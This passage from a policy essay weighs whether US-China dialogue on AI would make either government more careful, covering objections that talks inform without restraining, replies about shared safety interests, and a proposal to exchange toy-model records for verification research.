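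Daniel Castro of ITIF, a US technology policy institute, also supports joint research and testing, and argues that the two countries can do both without adopting the same laws. This is true of a toy-model test, since the universities need only a common format, but the countries' different research security rules could still prevent the test.

### Information without restraint

One objection to all these proposals is that dialogue may inform each government without making either more careful. The official talks involve no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). In September, Trump expressed reluctance about further guardrails, citing America's lead in AI, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A government could learn how its rival tests models and keep racing. It could also use the talks as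 an excuse to postpone real limits.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants the dialogue to aim for agreements that would constrain AI development in China and, to a modest degree, in the United States. Scher and colleagues want a much stronger agreement that would halt progress towards AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but they concede that there is no political will for it.

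The usual reply is that safety can benefit both countries even if they keep competing. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in safer AI whether or not it trusts China or slows its own development. MacCarthy and Schonander add that governments sometimes choose restraint for their own reasons. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and neither made this depend on the other's agreement.

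The reply is convincing for precautions that each country would want anyway, such as keeping dangerous models away from terrorists. It is much weaker for limits that could make a country lose its lead. A government would want evidence that its rival was also complying, and neither a dialogue nor a joint statement can provide that.

Verification research does not restrain anyone, but it could let the two governments limit training sooner if they later wanted to, because they would not have to start years of technical work from the beginning. They could show that they take this possibility seriously by giving researchers written permission to exchange toy-model records. Doing so would reveal almost nothing about either country's advanced AI and would not commit either government to a limit.
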